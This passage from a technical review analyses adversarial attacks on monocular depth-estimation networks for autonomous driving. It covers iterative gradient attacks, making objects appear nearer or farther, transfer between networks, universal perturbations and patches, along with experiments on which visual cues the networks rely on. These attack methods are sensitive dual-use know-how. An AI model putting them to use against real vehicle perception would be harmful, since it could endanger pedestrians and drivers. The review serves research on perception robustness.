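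The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the gradient once and changes every colour value by the full limit of 16 in the direction that should help the attack. The iterative version takes repeated steps of 1 instead, recalculating and clipping as in the loop of Wong and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues followed a formula that gives 20 rounds for a limit of 16, compared with the 500 that Wong and colleagues used. A further version adds momentum, so each step follows the accumulated gradients of all rounds so far and a single misleading gradient has less effect.

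The table shows the mean predicted distance inside the object masks, in metres, when the attacker has full access to the network.

| Core network | No attack | One step | 20 steps | 20 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| VGG-16 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.3 | 31.1 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

With repeated steps, the mean predicted distance rose from about 21 m to between 56 and 80 m. The increase was about three-quarters of that needed to reach the 100 m target on ResNet-50, and a little under half on ResNet-101. The same perturbations had far less effect on networks other than those Zhang and colleagues had computed them for.

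A single step moved the objects by only 3 to 10 m, even though the limit on the change to each colour value was the same. One step of 16 goes well beyond the region where the gradient is accurate, while small steps let the attacker recalculate the gradient and correct the direction. Momentum added at most 1.7 m, so almost all of the gain comes from this recalculation.

Zhang and colleagues identify ResNet-50 as the most fragile of the four networks and connect this with earlier findings that more accurate models are easier to attack. ResNet-50 does have the lowest error on unaltered images, and ResNet-101, whose predictions were the hardest to shift, has the highest. But ResNet-18 is more accurate than VGG-16, and its predictions shifted less. Such mixed results from only four networks are weak evidence for or against a general link between accuracy and fragility.

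To test how finely they could control one object, Zhang and colleagues used a black car that the network placed at 11.4 m on average. By changing the target, they shifted its mean predicted distance to values between 4.4 m and 80.8 m. In the pictures, the rest of the map barely changed, and a pole near the car kept its detail. They describe this as moving an object to an arbitrary distance, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because they demonstrated it on only one car in one image and the car's mean predicted distance never reached 100 m.

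If a car at 11.4 m appears to be at 4.4 m, a vehicle could brake hard for no reason. If it appears to be at 80.8 m, the vehicle might not brake at all. Blending an object into its background can cause a missed obstacle but not needless braking.

These shifts look far larger than those Wong and colleagues achieved on whole scenes, but Zhang and colleagues' limit, about 0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale, was also about three times as large. This comparison assumes that Wong and colleagues give their limits on the same scale. They never say so, but they support the assumption by noting in their supplement that the indoor network VNL divides images by the spread of the dataset's colour values, which multiplies them by about 5. The spread must then be about 0.2, which is normal on a 0-to-1 scale but impossibly small for photographs on a 0-to-255 scale.

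The networks, targets and error measures also differ between the two papers, so correcting for the different limits would not make their results comparable. Neither paper runs both targets on the same network at the same limit, which would show which kind of removal is easier.

### What a mean over the mask hides

A mean predicted distance of 80 m can result from very different depth maps. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels and is actually 20 m away. An attack might move all 100 pixels to 80 m, or it might move 75 of them to 100 m and leave 25 at 20 m. The mean is 80 m in both cases, but in the second a quarter of the car's pixels stay at the true distance, so a vehicle that brakes for the nearest surface in its path would still brake.

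The figures in the table are also averages over many objects, so they can hide differences from one object to another. An attack that moves every object to 80 m scores the same as one that moves three objects in four to 100 m and fails completely on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues do not report results separately for cars, people and riders. If people are harder to shift here, as they were in the category tests of Wong and colleagues, large shifts of cars could hide small shifts of pedestrians.

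The mean also undervalues blending. In the row of pixels above, a perfect interpolation raises the car's mean distance from 12 m to 32 m, and the constant target raises it to 100 m. The interpolated removal would therefore score as a weak attack on Zhang and colleagues' measure, although it leaves no trace of the car. The nearest few per cent of depths inside the mask would be a better measure of collision risk, and the share of pixels close to the fill would be a better measure of blending.

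The mean covers only the mask, so it doesn't describe the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues claim that their object attacks leave other depths in place, but they support this with example pictures and don't report the error outside the mask. Reporting it would have been useful because their loss penalises background errors only lightly.

*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) still uses this measure, calculating a target vehicle's mean depth over an area taken from the output of YOLO v8, an object detector. If that area is the detector's rectangular box, it includes some background around the vehicle, so the mean mixes the vehicle's depth with the background's even before any attack.

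### Whether a detector still sees the object

Driving systems commonly also run an object detector, which locates and labels each car or person in the image. This detector may well still find a pedestrian who is missing from the depth map. The attacks in both papers compute a perturbation against the depth network, and their losses include no term for fooling a separate detector. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how a detector performed on the images with removed or displaced objects.

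A detector offers less protection if it shares a network with depth estimation. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a network that estimates distance, labels each pixel, and detects motion and objects. They attacked one task at a time and examined the effect on the others. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes similar experiments that tracked each task's accuracy over 50 attack steps.

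Attacking the distance task also affected pixel labelling and object detection. The effect on motion detection was mostly small, which the 2022 work attributes to that task using two frames, only one of which the attacker had altered. An attack on distance can therefore disturb a detector in a shared network. But because these results measure accuracy over many objects, they do not show that the detector misses the same pedestrian the attacker removed from the depth map.

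Even a correct detection gives only the object's position in the image, so the software still needs its distance. If it takes that distance from the depth map, it will place a pedestrian who is 12 m away at 32 m or 100 m, depending on the attacker's target. If it uses lidar or radar instead, the altered image does not affect the distance. Software that receives both the detections and the depth map could also compare them, and slow down when they contradict each other, as when a pedestrian is detected where the depth map shows only smooth road.

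## Why the attacks work: experiments on what the networks look at

An attacker with full access to a depth network can easily make it predict some false scenes, but can hardly make it predict others at all. One explanation is that the networks rely on a few regularities of street scenes, such as how high in the image a car's tyres meet the road, and that the attacks exploit them. A rival explanation is that neural networks are oversensitive to small computed changes in an image, whatever they have learned about depth. Researchers have looked for evidence by editing photographs, blanking out pixels and confining attacks to part of an image.

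### Position and size as cues to distance

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, edited KITTI images and measured how the predictions of Monodepth changed. They expected only two cues to matter for the distance to an obstacle, its size in the image and its vertical position. Each gives a formula:

distance = f × H / h (from size)

distance = f × Y / y (from position)

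Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground. The first formula works only if the network has learned the true height of such objects. The second works for any object, but needs a flat road and a camera with a known height and angle. KITTI meets these conditions fairly well, because the cameras stayed fixed to one car.

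With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a 1.5 m tall car 15 m away is 70 pixels tall in the image, and its tyres touch the road 70 pixels below the horizon. At 30 m, both distances in the image halve to 35 pixels.

In real photographs, a car's position and size in the image change together. To separate these cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in other images, increasing the intended distance in steps up to three times the original. They changed position and size together, then only one of the two. They measured the predicted depth on a flat patch around the car's lights so that the car's apparent length could not affect the result. The table shows an example in which the distance of the car above is doubled, with their findings in the last column.

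| Edit | Tyres below horizon | Height of car | Distance from position | Distance from size | Monodepth's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 px | 70 px | 15 m | 15 m | Starting point |
| Position and size | 35 px | 35 px | 30 m | 30 m | Close to the intended distance |
| Position only | 35 px | 70 px | 30 m | 15 m | Slightly too far, and more variable |
| Size only | 70 px | 35 px | 15 m | 30 m | No change |

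Shrinking a car without moving its tyres had no effect on its predicted distance. That prediction is plausible, because the edited picture could equally show a 75 cm model car at 15 m. Likewise, the car that moved up without shrinking could be a 3 m van at 30 m. In both cases Monodepth's prediction is roughly right for an object of unknown size that stands on the road.

Size still had some influence, since the predictions varied more when a car's size did not match its position. But the network did not simply average the two cues, because an average would have put the car in the third row nearer than 30 m, and Monodepth tended to place such cars slightly too far away.

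### What happens when the camera tilts

The position formula fails if the camera tilts and the network does not account for the tilt. Suspension movement and slopes shift the horizon in KITTI images by up to about 10 pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon found that for each pixel of true shift, the horizon implied by Monodepth's depth map moved by only 0.60 pixels on average. When they simulated larger tilts of two or three degrees by cropping the images at different heights, it moved by 0.71 pixels per pixel of true shift. The depth maps also underestimated sideways tilts.

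Monodepth therefore seems to estimate the camera's angle partly from the image and partly by assuming the angle typical of its training images. Suppose the whole scene moves down by 10 pixels and the network attributes only 7 of them to the camera. It then places the tyres of the car at 30 m 38 pixels below the horizon instead of 35, which gives a distance of 27.6 m. In the experiments, the network's estimated distances to obstacles did change with the camera's angle.

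In *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a simulator. They trained a network similar to Monodepth2 on images from one simulated camera, then changed one property of that camera at a time. Lowering it from 1.5 m to 1.2 m made the predictions for the road and the objects on it much worse. By the position formula, a network that still assumes 1.5 m would place everything on the road 25% too far away. Stretching the image sideways did not have this effect, although it made every car about a third wider. The position cue accounted for most of the errors but not all, so Koledić and colleagues concluded that the network also uses other, unknown cues.

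### The edge where an object meets the road

A network that relies on vertical position first has to find where an object touches the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, and Monodepth predicted flat road in place of both. After they added a dark shadow underneath, both objects appeared in the depth map, though only the part of the fridge below the gap between its two doors was visible. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow, which gives the car a strong bottom edge.

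Familiar shape and texture mattered less. A plain black triangle appeared in the depth map as an obstacle, at a distance that seemed to depend on the position of its lowest point. Removing the middle of a car made no significant difference, and a car reduced to its bottom and side edges still appeared almost complete. Without the bottom edge, the two sides appeared as separate thin objects. The findings about edges and shadows come from a few example images, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements of position and size.

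The experiments suggest that an attacker who wants to remove a car should concentrate on the strip where it meets the road. Wong and colleagues found that their perturbations were strongest along outlines and on the road, which is consistent with this, and concluded that depth networks rely heavily on edges to set the scale of a scene. But a strong perturbation at an edge shows only that the output is sensitive there, and they report no attack confined to the bottom edge, which would have been a more direct test.

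### How many pixels a prediction needs

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, measured how much of an image they could remove before the depth map changed. They trained a second network to produce a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, multiplied the image by this mask and gave the result to the unchanged depth network. Training minimised

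difference between the two depth maps + λ × average mask value

The first term preserves the original prediction, and the second removes pixels. A larger λ removes more of them.

Hu and colleagues describe the remaining pixels as sparse and the accuracy as similar, which overstates the result. At the setting they chose for their analysis, the mask kept 36% of the pixels of indoor images, and the RMSE rose by more than a third, from 0.555 to 0.758 m. Keeping 92% of the pixels raised the error only to 0.568 m, while keeping 22% raised it to 0.882 m.

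The masks kept some edges and dropped others, more or less regardless of contrast. In one driving scene, the mask included a guard rail but left out the white line on the road, although both are strong edges. When Hu and colleagues used an ordinary edge map as the mask instead, the predictions were less accurate. The driving masks also nearly always included the area around the vanishing point, where the lines of the road converge. Hu and colleagues mention two possible explanations. The networks may use perspective, or it may only be that training on errors in metres gives distant surfaces more weight.

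For small objects, the masks covered the inside as well as the outline. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise objects and use their size. This seems to contradict the car edits, but the two studies used different networks, and the position formula is most useful for a camera fixed to a vehicle. Koledić and colleagues consider size the most common cue indoors. A network might instead need the inside of an object to separate it from its background, so the masks do not prove that the networks use size.

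The second network learns whatever mask helps the depth network reproduce its original output, so the mask's shape may itself carry information, such as an object's outline, that the remaining pixels lack. The masks show what is enough for a prediction under these conditions, which may differ from what the depth network uses on the whole image.

### Attacks from inside and outside an outline

Wong and colleagues restricted which pixels the attacker could change, rather than blanking pixels out. They repeated their object removals with the perturbation v applied only inside the object mask M (M × v), and then only outside it ((1 − M) × v).

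When the attack changed only pixels on the object, one cyclist vanished completely, while in another example only the outer part of the object disappeared. When it changed only the surroundings, parts of the objects still disappeared. Wong and colleagues infer that the networks use context from the whole scene to predict the depth of one object. They also ask whether something like a billboard could make a car disappear, which would need a pattern that still works when printed.

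The outside attacks prove that the depth predicted on an object depends on pixels beyond it, but not that those pixels are far away. An outline drawn around a car may exclude its shadow and the road next to its tyres, so an attack on the "surroundings" can still alter the edge that mattered most in the experiments with the fridge and the dog. To show that distant context matters, an attacker would have to leave a gap around the object and widen it step by step. Wong and colleagues report no such test, and they again present pictures without success rates.

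The number of pixels an attack can change also matters. In the invented predictor from the discussion of scaling, which adds up small contributions from the whole image, changing every pixel moved a surface by 2.2 m. If an object fills 1% of the image and all pixels have equal influence, an attack confined to the object would move it by about 2 cm, and an attack confined to the surroundings would move it by almost the full 2.2 m. In the examples, however, attacks on the object sometimes removed it entirely, while attacks on the surroundings left some of it behind. Per pixel, the object therefore seems to have far more influence than its surroundings.

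This comparison is somewhat unfair to the outside attack, which has to alter the surrounding pixels while keeping their predicted depth unchanged. Even so, the results suggest that the networks rely mainly on local evidence, though the surroundings can change the prediction.

### Scenes mirrored and turned upside down

Wong and colleagues tested whether Monodepth2 had learned the usual layout of a street, with near road at the bottom and distant surfaces or sky at the top. They tried to make it output its own depth map upside down and, for comparison, mirrored left to right. The upside-down map was the hardest whole-scene target they measured, with an error of about 15% even at the largest limit, 0.02. When the attack failed, parts of the road and the cars stayed at the bottom of the depth map. The depth maps from more successful attempts still contained ripples.

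These attacks can leave an error of 15% and still mostly succeed, although the same error would mean complete failure for an attack that aimed at a 10% shift. Suppose the bottom half of a scene is 10 m away, the top half is 40 m away, and the attack tries to swap the two distances. If it had no effect, the error would be 30/40 in the bottom half and 30/10 in the top half, an average of 188%. If it succeeded everywhere except in a fifth of the image, where the predicted distance to the road stayed at 10 m instead of changing to 40 m, the error would be 0.2 × 30/40, or 15%. The real attacks may therefore have produced most of the change they aimed for.

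The comparison with mirroring has the same problem. The left and right sides of a street often have similar depths, so a mirrored target may require much less change than an upside-down one. This could explain part of the difference in difficulty, even if the networks had not learned that road is below and sky above.

Wong and colleagues got better evidence from a simpler check, in which they turned the photographs upside down and gave them to Monodepth2 without any perturbation. The network still predicted near surfaces in the bottom half, which now showed sky, and distant ones in the top half, which showed road and cars. Some error was to be expected, since upside-down streets are unlike anything in the training data, but a fixed rule about layout would produce this particular error. The result also agrees with the evidence that Monodepth only partly corrects for camera tilt.

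Indoors the order reversed, and the upside-down target was easier than the mirrored one. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the variety of indoor layouts, which makes a network less likely to learn that near surfaces are at the bottom. Their other explanation is that rooms are rarely symmetrical from left to right, so mirroring requires a larger change than it does on a street. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It covered only 20 indoor images and used VNL, which differs from Monodepth2 in architecture and training. Dividing each error by the error of an attack with no effect would have removed much of the difference between the targets, and training one architecture on both kinds of scene would have removed the difference between the networks.

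### Exploited cues or general sensitivity

These regularities aren't needed to explain why a small perturbation can have a large effect. A small perturbation also shifted the output of the invented predictor, which did not represent roads, horizons or shadows. Image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, even though they don't estimate distance.

Van Dijk and de Croon's colour tests support this. When they replaced the hue and saturation of KITTI images with false colours but kept the brightness, Monodepth's average relative error rose only from 12.4% to 12.8%. The false colours preserved edges and shading but visibly changed the images, altering many colour values by far more than 0.02. Yet an attacker can shift the predicted distance of a whole scene by 10% or more with changes of only 0.02, computed from the network's gradients. In the colour tests, the error rose much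 further only when each object was painted in one flat colour. It reached 19.2% with unrealistic colours and 24.4% with the average colour of each type of object, perhaps because realistic averages leave less contrast between neighbouring objects.

Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that attacks work mostly through pixels that carry no important depth cue. Their untargeted attack on a network for indoor scenes raised its RMSE from 0.555 to 1.792 m. When they blanked out the pixels that a mask like the one described above had marked as unnecessary, the error fell to 0.706 m. Blanking out the same pixels in the unattacked image gave 0.683 m, so the masking removed almost all the error added by the attack.

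If the mask kept about a third of the pixels and each pixel contributed equally, roughly a third of the damage should have remained, but only about 2% did. This supports Hu and Okatani's explanation, although they computed the mask from the clean image, which the network under attack would not have. Blanking out most of an image also changes how the network responds to the rest, which could spoil a finely tuned perturbation whichever pixels remain. Blanking out the same number of random pixels would have been a useful control, but they do not report one. When they recomputed a one-step attack against the depth network and mask together, the error returned to 1.108 m, close to the 1.139 m that a one-step attack caused without a mask. This attack could also distort the mask, so it does not show which pixels caused the damage.

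Hu and Okatani also noticed that their perturbations looked random and had no visible relation to the important pixels, whereas those of Wong and colleagues followed outlines. The attack methods probably explain much of this difference. Hu and Okatani used only the sign of each gradient, so pixels with weak and strong influence changed by equal steps. Wong and colleagues also used the gradient's size, so the most influential pixels changed the most.

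General sensitivity better explains why the attacks exist at all, since it applies equally to networks that do not estimate depth. The learned regularities help explain which attacks are hard. Both can be true of the same network. For example, a strong expectation about layout may be why it is hard to make a network predict an upside-down street, even with a computed perturbation.

### Whether newer models use the same cues

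Most of these experiments used networks from 2016 to 2019. Depth foundation models learn from images from cameras at many different heights and angles, so no single rule can convert vertical position into metres. Koledić and colleagues claim that networks trained on such mixed data to predict relative depth rely entirely on the relative size of objects, but they did not test this.

The geometry does not force that conclusion. If a network can find the horizon, position still gives relative distance on flat ground, because the camera's height and focal length cancel out:

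distance of A / distance of B = y of B / y of A

A car whose tyres are 35 pixels below the horizon is twice as far away as one at 70 pixels, whether the camera is on a car roof or in someone's hand.

In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) examined what information newer models contain. They froze 20 large vision models and trained a small network, called a probe, on their internal features. One task was to find the horizon. If the probe can learn to do this from the features, they must contain information about the horizon. The other tasks were to find the vanishing point, match shadows to objects, recognise when one object partly hides another, judge which of two objects is really larger, and order parts of a textured surface by depth.

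Depth Anything V2 had the best average score. DINOv2, which provides its encoder, reached the top five without any training on depth. No model did well on all six tasks, and DINOv2 was comparatively poor at using texture. Across the 20 models, those that scored better on the cues also tended to estimate depth better.

Newer models therefore contain information about both the horizon and object size, but a successful probe doesn't show that they use it to predict depth. Danier and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks. Its indoor depth accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.1% with the new features alone and rose to 88.5% with the new and old features combined. Adding random noise instead of the new features gave 87.6%, so the new features helped slightly.

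*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes three main groups of depth-related features inside DINO, which respond to perspective lines, to soft shading and cast shadows, and to abrupt changes in texture. Shadows also came up with the fridge and the dog. This evidence, too, is about a general vision model, and a depth network built on such a model may use its features differently.

A direct test would repeat the car edits on a current depth model. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable design. It tests models that combine images with text on rendered scenes where object size and vertical position can agree or conflict with true depth. The same scenes could be used to test depth networks.

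Such tests need careful controls, as Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Plausible Is Not Proven*. They used measured cues to assign likely causes, such as an object boundary or a plain surface, to the errors that eight depth models, including Depth Anything V2, made on unattacked images. The assigned causes matched the judgement of five people no better than chance. The researchers then edited images to remove the supposed cause and compared each region with a similar one that did not have it. Only one of the four edit tests supported the explanation, and they class it as exploratory because they had changed the controls after an earlier test found no effect.

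## Other networks, other images and newer models

The attackers in the experiments so far had full access to the network and computed a new perturbation for every image. An outsider may have to use a perturbation computed for a different network, or one pattern prepared in advance for unseen images. Both restrictions weaken attacks on depth networks considerably, and targeted attacks weaken most when the perturbation was computed for a different network.

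### From one network to another

Zhang and colleagues tested each perturbation on the network they had computed it for and on their three other networks. All four were trained on the same KITTI images and differed only in their core network, which favoured transfer. The table gives results in metres for the momentum version of the attack. Without an attack, the RMSE is 4.2 to 4.7 m and the mean object distance is about 21 m.

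| Computed on | RMSE, same network | RMSE, other three | Object distance, same network | Object distance, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32.4 | 9.6–16.7 | 72.4 | 25.6–35.5 |
| VGG-16 | 36.2 | 8.3–12.5 | 76.5 | 22.8–27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.4 | 8.5–10.5 | 79.8 | 24.0–25.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.5 | 9.0–11.7 | 56.7 | 23.7–26.9 |

The untargeted attack with repeated steps raised the RMSE to between 25 and 42 m on the network it was made for, depending on the network and on whether the attack used momentum. The errors were much smaller on the other networks, where the RMSE ranged from 6.3 to 16.7 m across all three methods, but even the weakest attack there raised the error by about a third.

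The object attack, which aimed to push the predicted distance of cars, people and riders to 100 m, was much weaker on networks other than the one it was made for. There, the predicted distance was usually 1.1 to 1.3 times the original. The largest increase, when an attack made on ResNet-18 was tested on ResNet-50, was to 1.7 times the original, or 35.5 m, which is less than a fifth of the way to the target.

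The methods that did the most damage on the network they were computed on were not the ones that transferred best. On that network, repeated steps without momentum gave an RMSE two to four times that of a single step. On the other networks, the single step did more damage in nine of the twelve pairings, and repeated steps did more in only two. This is probably due to overfitting, as each recalculation of the gradient fits the perturbation more closely to peculiarities of one network that the others do not share. Adding momentum made repeated steps slightly weaker on their own network but stronger in all twelve pairings, perhaps because the accumulated gradients smooth out some of these peculiarities.

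Transfer also depended on which network was attacked. Perturbations transferred much more strongly from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 (16.7 m) than in the opposite direction (10.5 m), so the similarity of two networks is not enough to predict how well a perturbation will transfer.

Zhang and colleagues do not compare these results with random noise of the same strength. Their attacks can change every colour value by up to 16 brightness steps, and random noise that strong might cause some of the damage they measured on the other networks.

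### Why damage transfers better than a chosen scene

A perturbation computed for one network still disturbs another network's depth predictions, but no longer in the direction the attacker chose. Suppose the second network correctly places a surface at 20 m, and the perturbation moves half of its pixels 8 m farther away and half 8 m nearer. The mean distance stays at 20 m, but the RMSE rises from 0 to 8 m because squaring removes the sign of each error. This is a success for an attacker who only wants to cause errors. An attacker who wanted a 10% shift, to 22 m everywhere, is worse off than with no attack, because the pixels now miss the target by 6 m or 10 m and the average error against it rises from 9% to 36%.

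More generally, if the disturbance is unrelated to the errors the network already makes, the squared errors add up:

new RMSE = √(old RMSE² + disturbance²)

A disturbance of 8 m raises an RMSE of 4.2 m to 9.0 m, whichever way the predicted depths of individual pixels shift. A targeted attack succeeds only if those depths shift by prescribed amounts, which is unlikely to happen by chance on a network that responds differently to the same image changes.

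The one-step attacks of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. On other networks, the untargeted version raised the RMSE in all twelve pairings. The targeted version was meant to increase the predicted distance to objects, but in eight of the twelve it slightly reduced it.

### One perturbation for two networks

Wong and colleagues tested transfer with their scaling attack, in which only a controlled shift counts as success. Perturbations did not transfer in either direction between PackNet and Monodepth or Monodepth2. Although Monodepth2 is the direct successor of Monodepth and trains with a similar loss, transfer between these two was also poor and became worse as the perturbation limit rose. Wong and colleagues, too, suggest overfitting as a possible reason.

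They then looked for a perturbation that would work on both Monodepth networks. Adding the two separate perturbations together shifted both predictions, almost at full strength with a limit of 0.002 but less effectively at higher limits. Optimising one perturbation for both networks at once worked better. At all four limits, it shifted each network's predictions as accurately as one computed for that network alone.

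A perturbation made for one network can fail on another even when a single perturbation could work on both. Suppose we add a second predictor to the invented one from the discussion of scaling, with weights of the same size but unrelated signs. The pattern that moves the first predictor's surface by 2.2 m acts like random noise on the second, typically moving its surface by less than 4 mm. But the two predictors' weights have the same sign for about half of the colour values, and changing only those values moves both surfaces by about 1.1 m.

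In this example, the joint perturbation has half the strength of a separate one. An attack has strength to spare at a limit of 0.02, where shifts on Monodepth2 can reach up to 45%. At 0.002, the attack falls short of a 10% target on one network, so a joint attack should do visibly worse. Wong and colleagues found no such loss. This supports their conclusion that the two networks are vulnerable to some of the same changes, even though the separately computed perturbations mostly did not include them.

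Their summary states that perturbations crafted for multiple networks can fool all of them equally well, but they tested the joint attack on only two networks and had full access to both. They did not test whether the joint perturbation also fools PackNet. An attacker without access to the target network would need that kind of evidence, that a perturbation computed on several networks works on one left out of the computation. Zhang and colleagues had four suitable networks but computed each perturbation on only one of them.

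The joint attack would still help an attacker who has copies of a few candidate networks and knows that the target is one of them, but not which one. This weakens Wong and colleagues' argument that their perturbations are harmless in practice because they do not transfer.

### One pattern for many images

Zhang and colleagues built their universal perturbation from 17,913 KITTI images, which they went through twice:

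1. Start with a random pattern.
2. Take a small batch of images and attack them, following the gradient that increases their average depth error.
3. Average the resulting changes over the batch to get a single pattern.
4. Multiply this pattern by a learning rate, add it to the universal perturbation and continue with the next batch.

Averaging keeps the changes that the images have in common. If the attack raises a colour value by 16 in every image of the batch, the average change is also 16, but if it raises the value by 16 in half of the images and lowers it by 16 in the other half, the changes cancel. Each batch starts from unaltered images, so the procedure never tests how well the accumulated pattern works. As printed, it also never clips that pattern to the limit set in the attack's definition.

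In a second version, the perturbation also had to fool PSPNet, a network that labels every pixel with a category such as road, car or person. The attack pushed PSPNet towards the label it gave the lowest probability and pushed the depth predictions away from the true depths. Zhang and colleagues scaled the two gradients to the same total size and gave each a weight of one half, so that neither task would dominate.

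They tested the results on the 6,852 validation images with three of the four depth networks. The table shows the range of RMSEs across these networks, in metres. Without an attack, the networks' RMSEs are 4.2 to 4.4 m.

| Method | Depth only | Depth and pixel labels |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 6.0–6.8 | 6.7–8.2 |
| Repeated steps | 6.1–6.9 | 5.6–6.0 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 7.2–7.5 | 8.6–9.8 |

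Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels help because they add information about the scene's content. This doesn't explain why repeated steps without momentum did worse with the labels on all three networks, a result they don't discuss.

The highest RMSE from a universal perturbation was 9.8 m, on ResNet-50, about a quarter of what the per-image attack with momentum achieved on the same network. When the labels were not used, a universal perturbation did less damage to the network it was made for than the same method's per-image perturbations did to a different network. Zhang and colleagues did not test their universal perturbations on other networks or use them to make a network predict a chosen distance.

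### Flattening the features inside the network

In *Monocular Depth Estimators*, Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020) tested both restrictions together. They attacked six self-supervised networks, including Monodepth and Monodepth2, with one fixed perturbation per network. They trained a separate generator network on more than 45,000 KITTI frames to turn random noise into the perturbation.

Their loss does not measure the depth map. It uses the depth network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers pass on to one another. For each layer, they multiply the features of the unaltered image by those of the attacked image and calculate the variance of the products:

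F = F_attacked × F_original

loss = sum over layers of W × log(1 + mean(F²) − mean(F)²)

W is a weight chosen for each layer. Suppose a layer's features for the original image are 1, 1, 1 and 3. With no attack, the products are 1, 1, 1 and 9, with a variance of 12. If the attack changes the features to 3, 3, 3 and 1, every product is 3 and the variance is zero. Minimising the loss therefore strengthens weak features and weakens strong ones, which leaves the decoder, the part that turns features into a depth map, with little useful information about the scene. With this loss, the attacker cannot control what the wrong depth map looks like.

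The next table shows how much the attacks raised each network's RMSE at a limit of 0.05, which is about 13 brightness steps if the images use a 0-to-1 scale. The networks SFM, DDVO, B2F and SCSFM learned from video.

| Network under attack | Its own fixed pattern | A new pattern for each image | Fixed patterns from the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 35% | 70% | 2–11% |
| DDVO | 100% | 144% | 5–17% |
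| B2F | 31% | 98% | 8–18% |
| SCSFM | 25% | 79% | 4–15% |
| Monodepth | 31% | 71% | 2–7% |
| Monodepth2 | 101% | 171% | 7–18% |

Fixed patterns did between about a third and two-thirds as much damage as image-specific ones, a much larger share than Zhang and colleagues found. This may be because the image-specific attack was weaker here. It also came from a trained generator, whereas Zhang and colleagues optimised each perturbation separately.

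The attacks lost most of their effect on other networks. They raised RMSE by 2% to 18%, which would turn an error of 5 m into 5.1 to 5.9 m, though Mathew and colleagues call them successful. Of the five patterns, Monodepth's had the least effect on Monodepth2, so a close relation between two networks did not help the attack transfer here either.

The fixed patterns were also weak at low limits. At 0.01, they raised the error by only 1% to 3% even on the networks they were computed for, and a one-step attack computed for each image did slightly better on all six. At the same nominal limit, Wong and colleagues could shift the predicted distance of a whole scene by 30%. The fixed patterns clearly beat the one-step attack at 0.05, but Mathew and colleagues do not compare them with a multi-step attack. Attacking only the final layer had little effect in their tests, whereas Wong and colleagues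 and Zhang and colleagues achieved large effects with losses on the final depth map.

Five of the six networks learned from video, which leaves the scale of their depth predictions unknown. Mathew and colleagues do not say how they set this scale. If they used median scaling on the attacked images, their figures leave out any uniform shift in predicted distance.

They also pasted small square patches into the images, at random positions and rotated by random quarter turns. A patch of 72 × 72 pixels covers about 1% of a KITTI image. It raised the RMSE by 13% to 43% on the network it was made for and by up to 27% on others. On Monodepth2, patches made for other networks raised the RMSE by 11% to 13%, almost as much as the 13% from its own patch.

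This looks like much better transfer than the full-image perturbations achieved, but a patch also hides whatever is behind it, so a plain grey square might cause some of the same error. Mathew and colleagues report no test with one. They observe that the damage spreads well beyond the patch. Their pictures support this, but the RMSE cannot confirm it, because on Monodepth2 an error of about 24 m confined to the patch would be enough to produce the whole 13% rise. They also tested whether a patch made on KITTI works on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, but they show the results only in pictures.

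### Searching with the depth maps alone

An attacker who can send images to a network and read the depth maps it returns can attack it directly, without transferring an attack from another network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) attacks two networks this way. The attack changes the texture of a target object by evolutionary search, which tries many candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them again. Depth networks suit this method because they return a continuous value for every pixel, so the attacker can measure even a small improvement.

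Attacking a network without access to it is difficult because it takes many attempts. The simplest way to estimate the gradient in this case is to change one colour value at a time and see how the output responds. For an image at Monodepth2's resolution, each step takes 368,640 queries, or over two hours at 22 milliseconds per query. Changing only the texture of one object leaves fewer values to search. Kusakabe and colleagues also used an evolutionary search for their projected light.

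### Depth networks built on DINOv2

The networks in these transfer tests date from 2020 or earlier. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked depth networks built on DINOv2, the source of Depth Anything's encoder. They tested two sizes of DINOv2, each with a small network, called a head, that turns its features into depth. They used indoor images from the NYU dataset and a limit of 8/255, or eight brightness steps. That is half the limit of Zhang and colleagues and about 1.6 times the largest limit of Wong and colleagues.

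| Attack | RMSE, smaller model | RMSE, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 m | 0.46 m |
| Through the depth head | 2.60 m | 2.74 m |
| On the encoder's attention | 1.50 m | 1.35 m |
| On the encoder's output features | 1.44 m | 1.07 m |
| On both attention and features | 1.46 m | 1.34 m |

The strongest attack, DepthPGD, has full access to the encoder and the head and follows the gradient of the depth error. It raised the RMSE to between five and six times its normal value.

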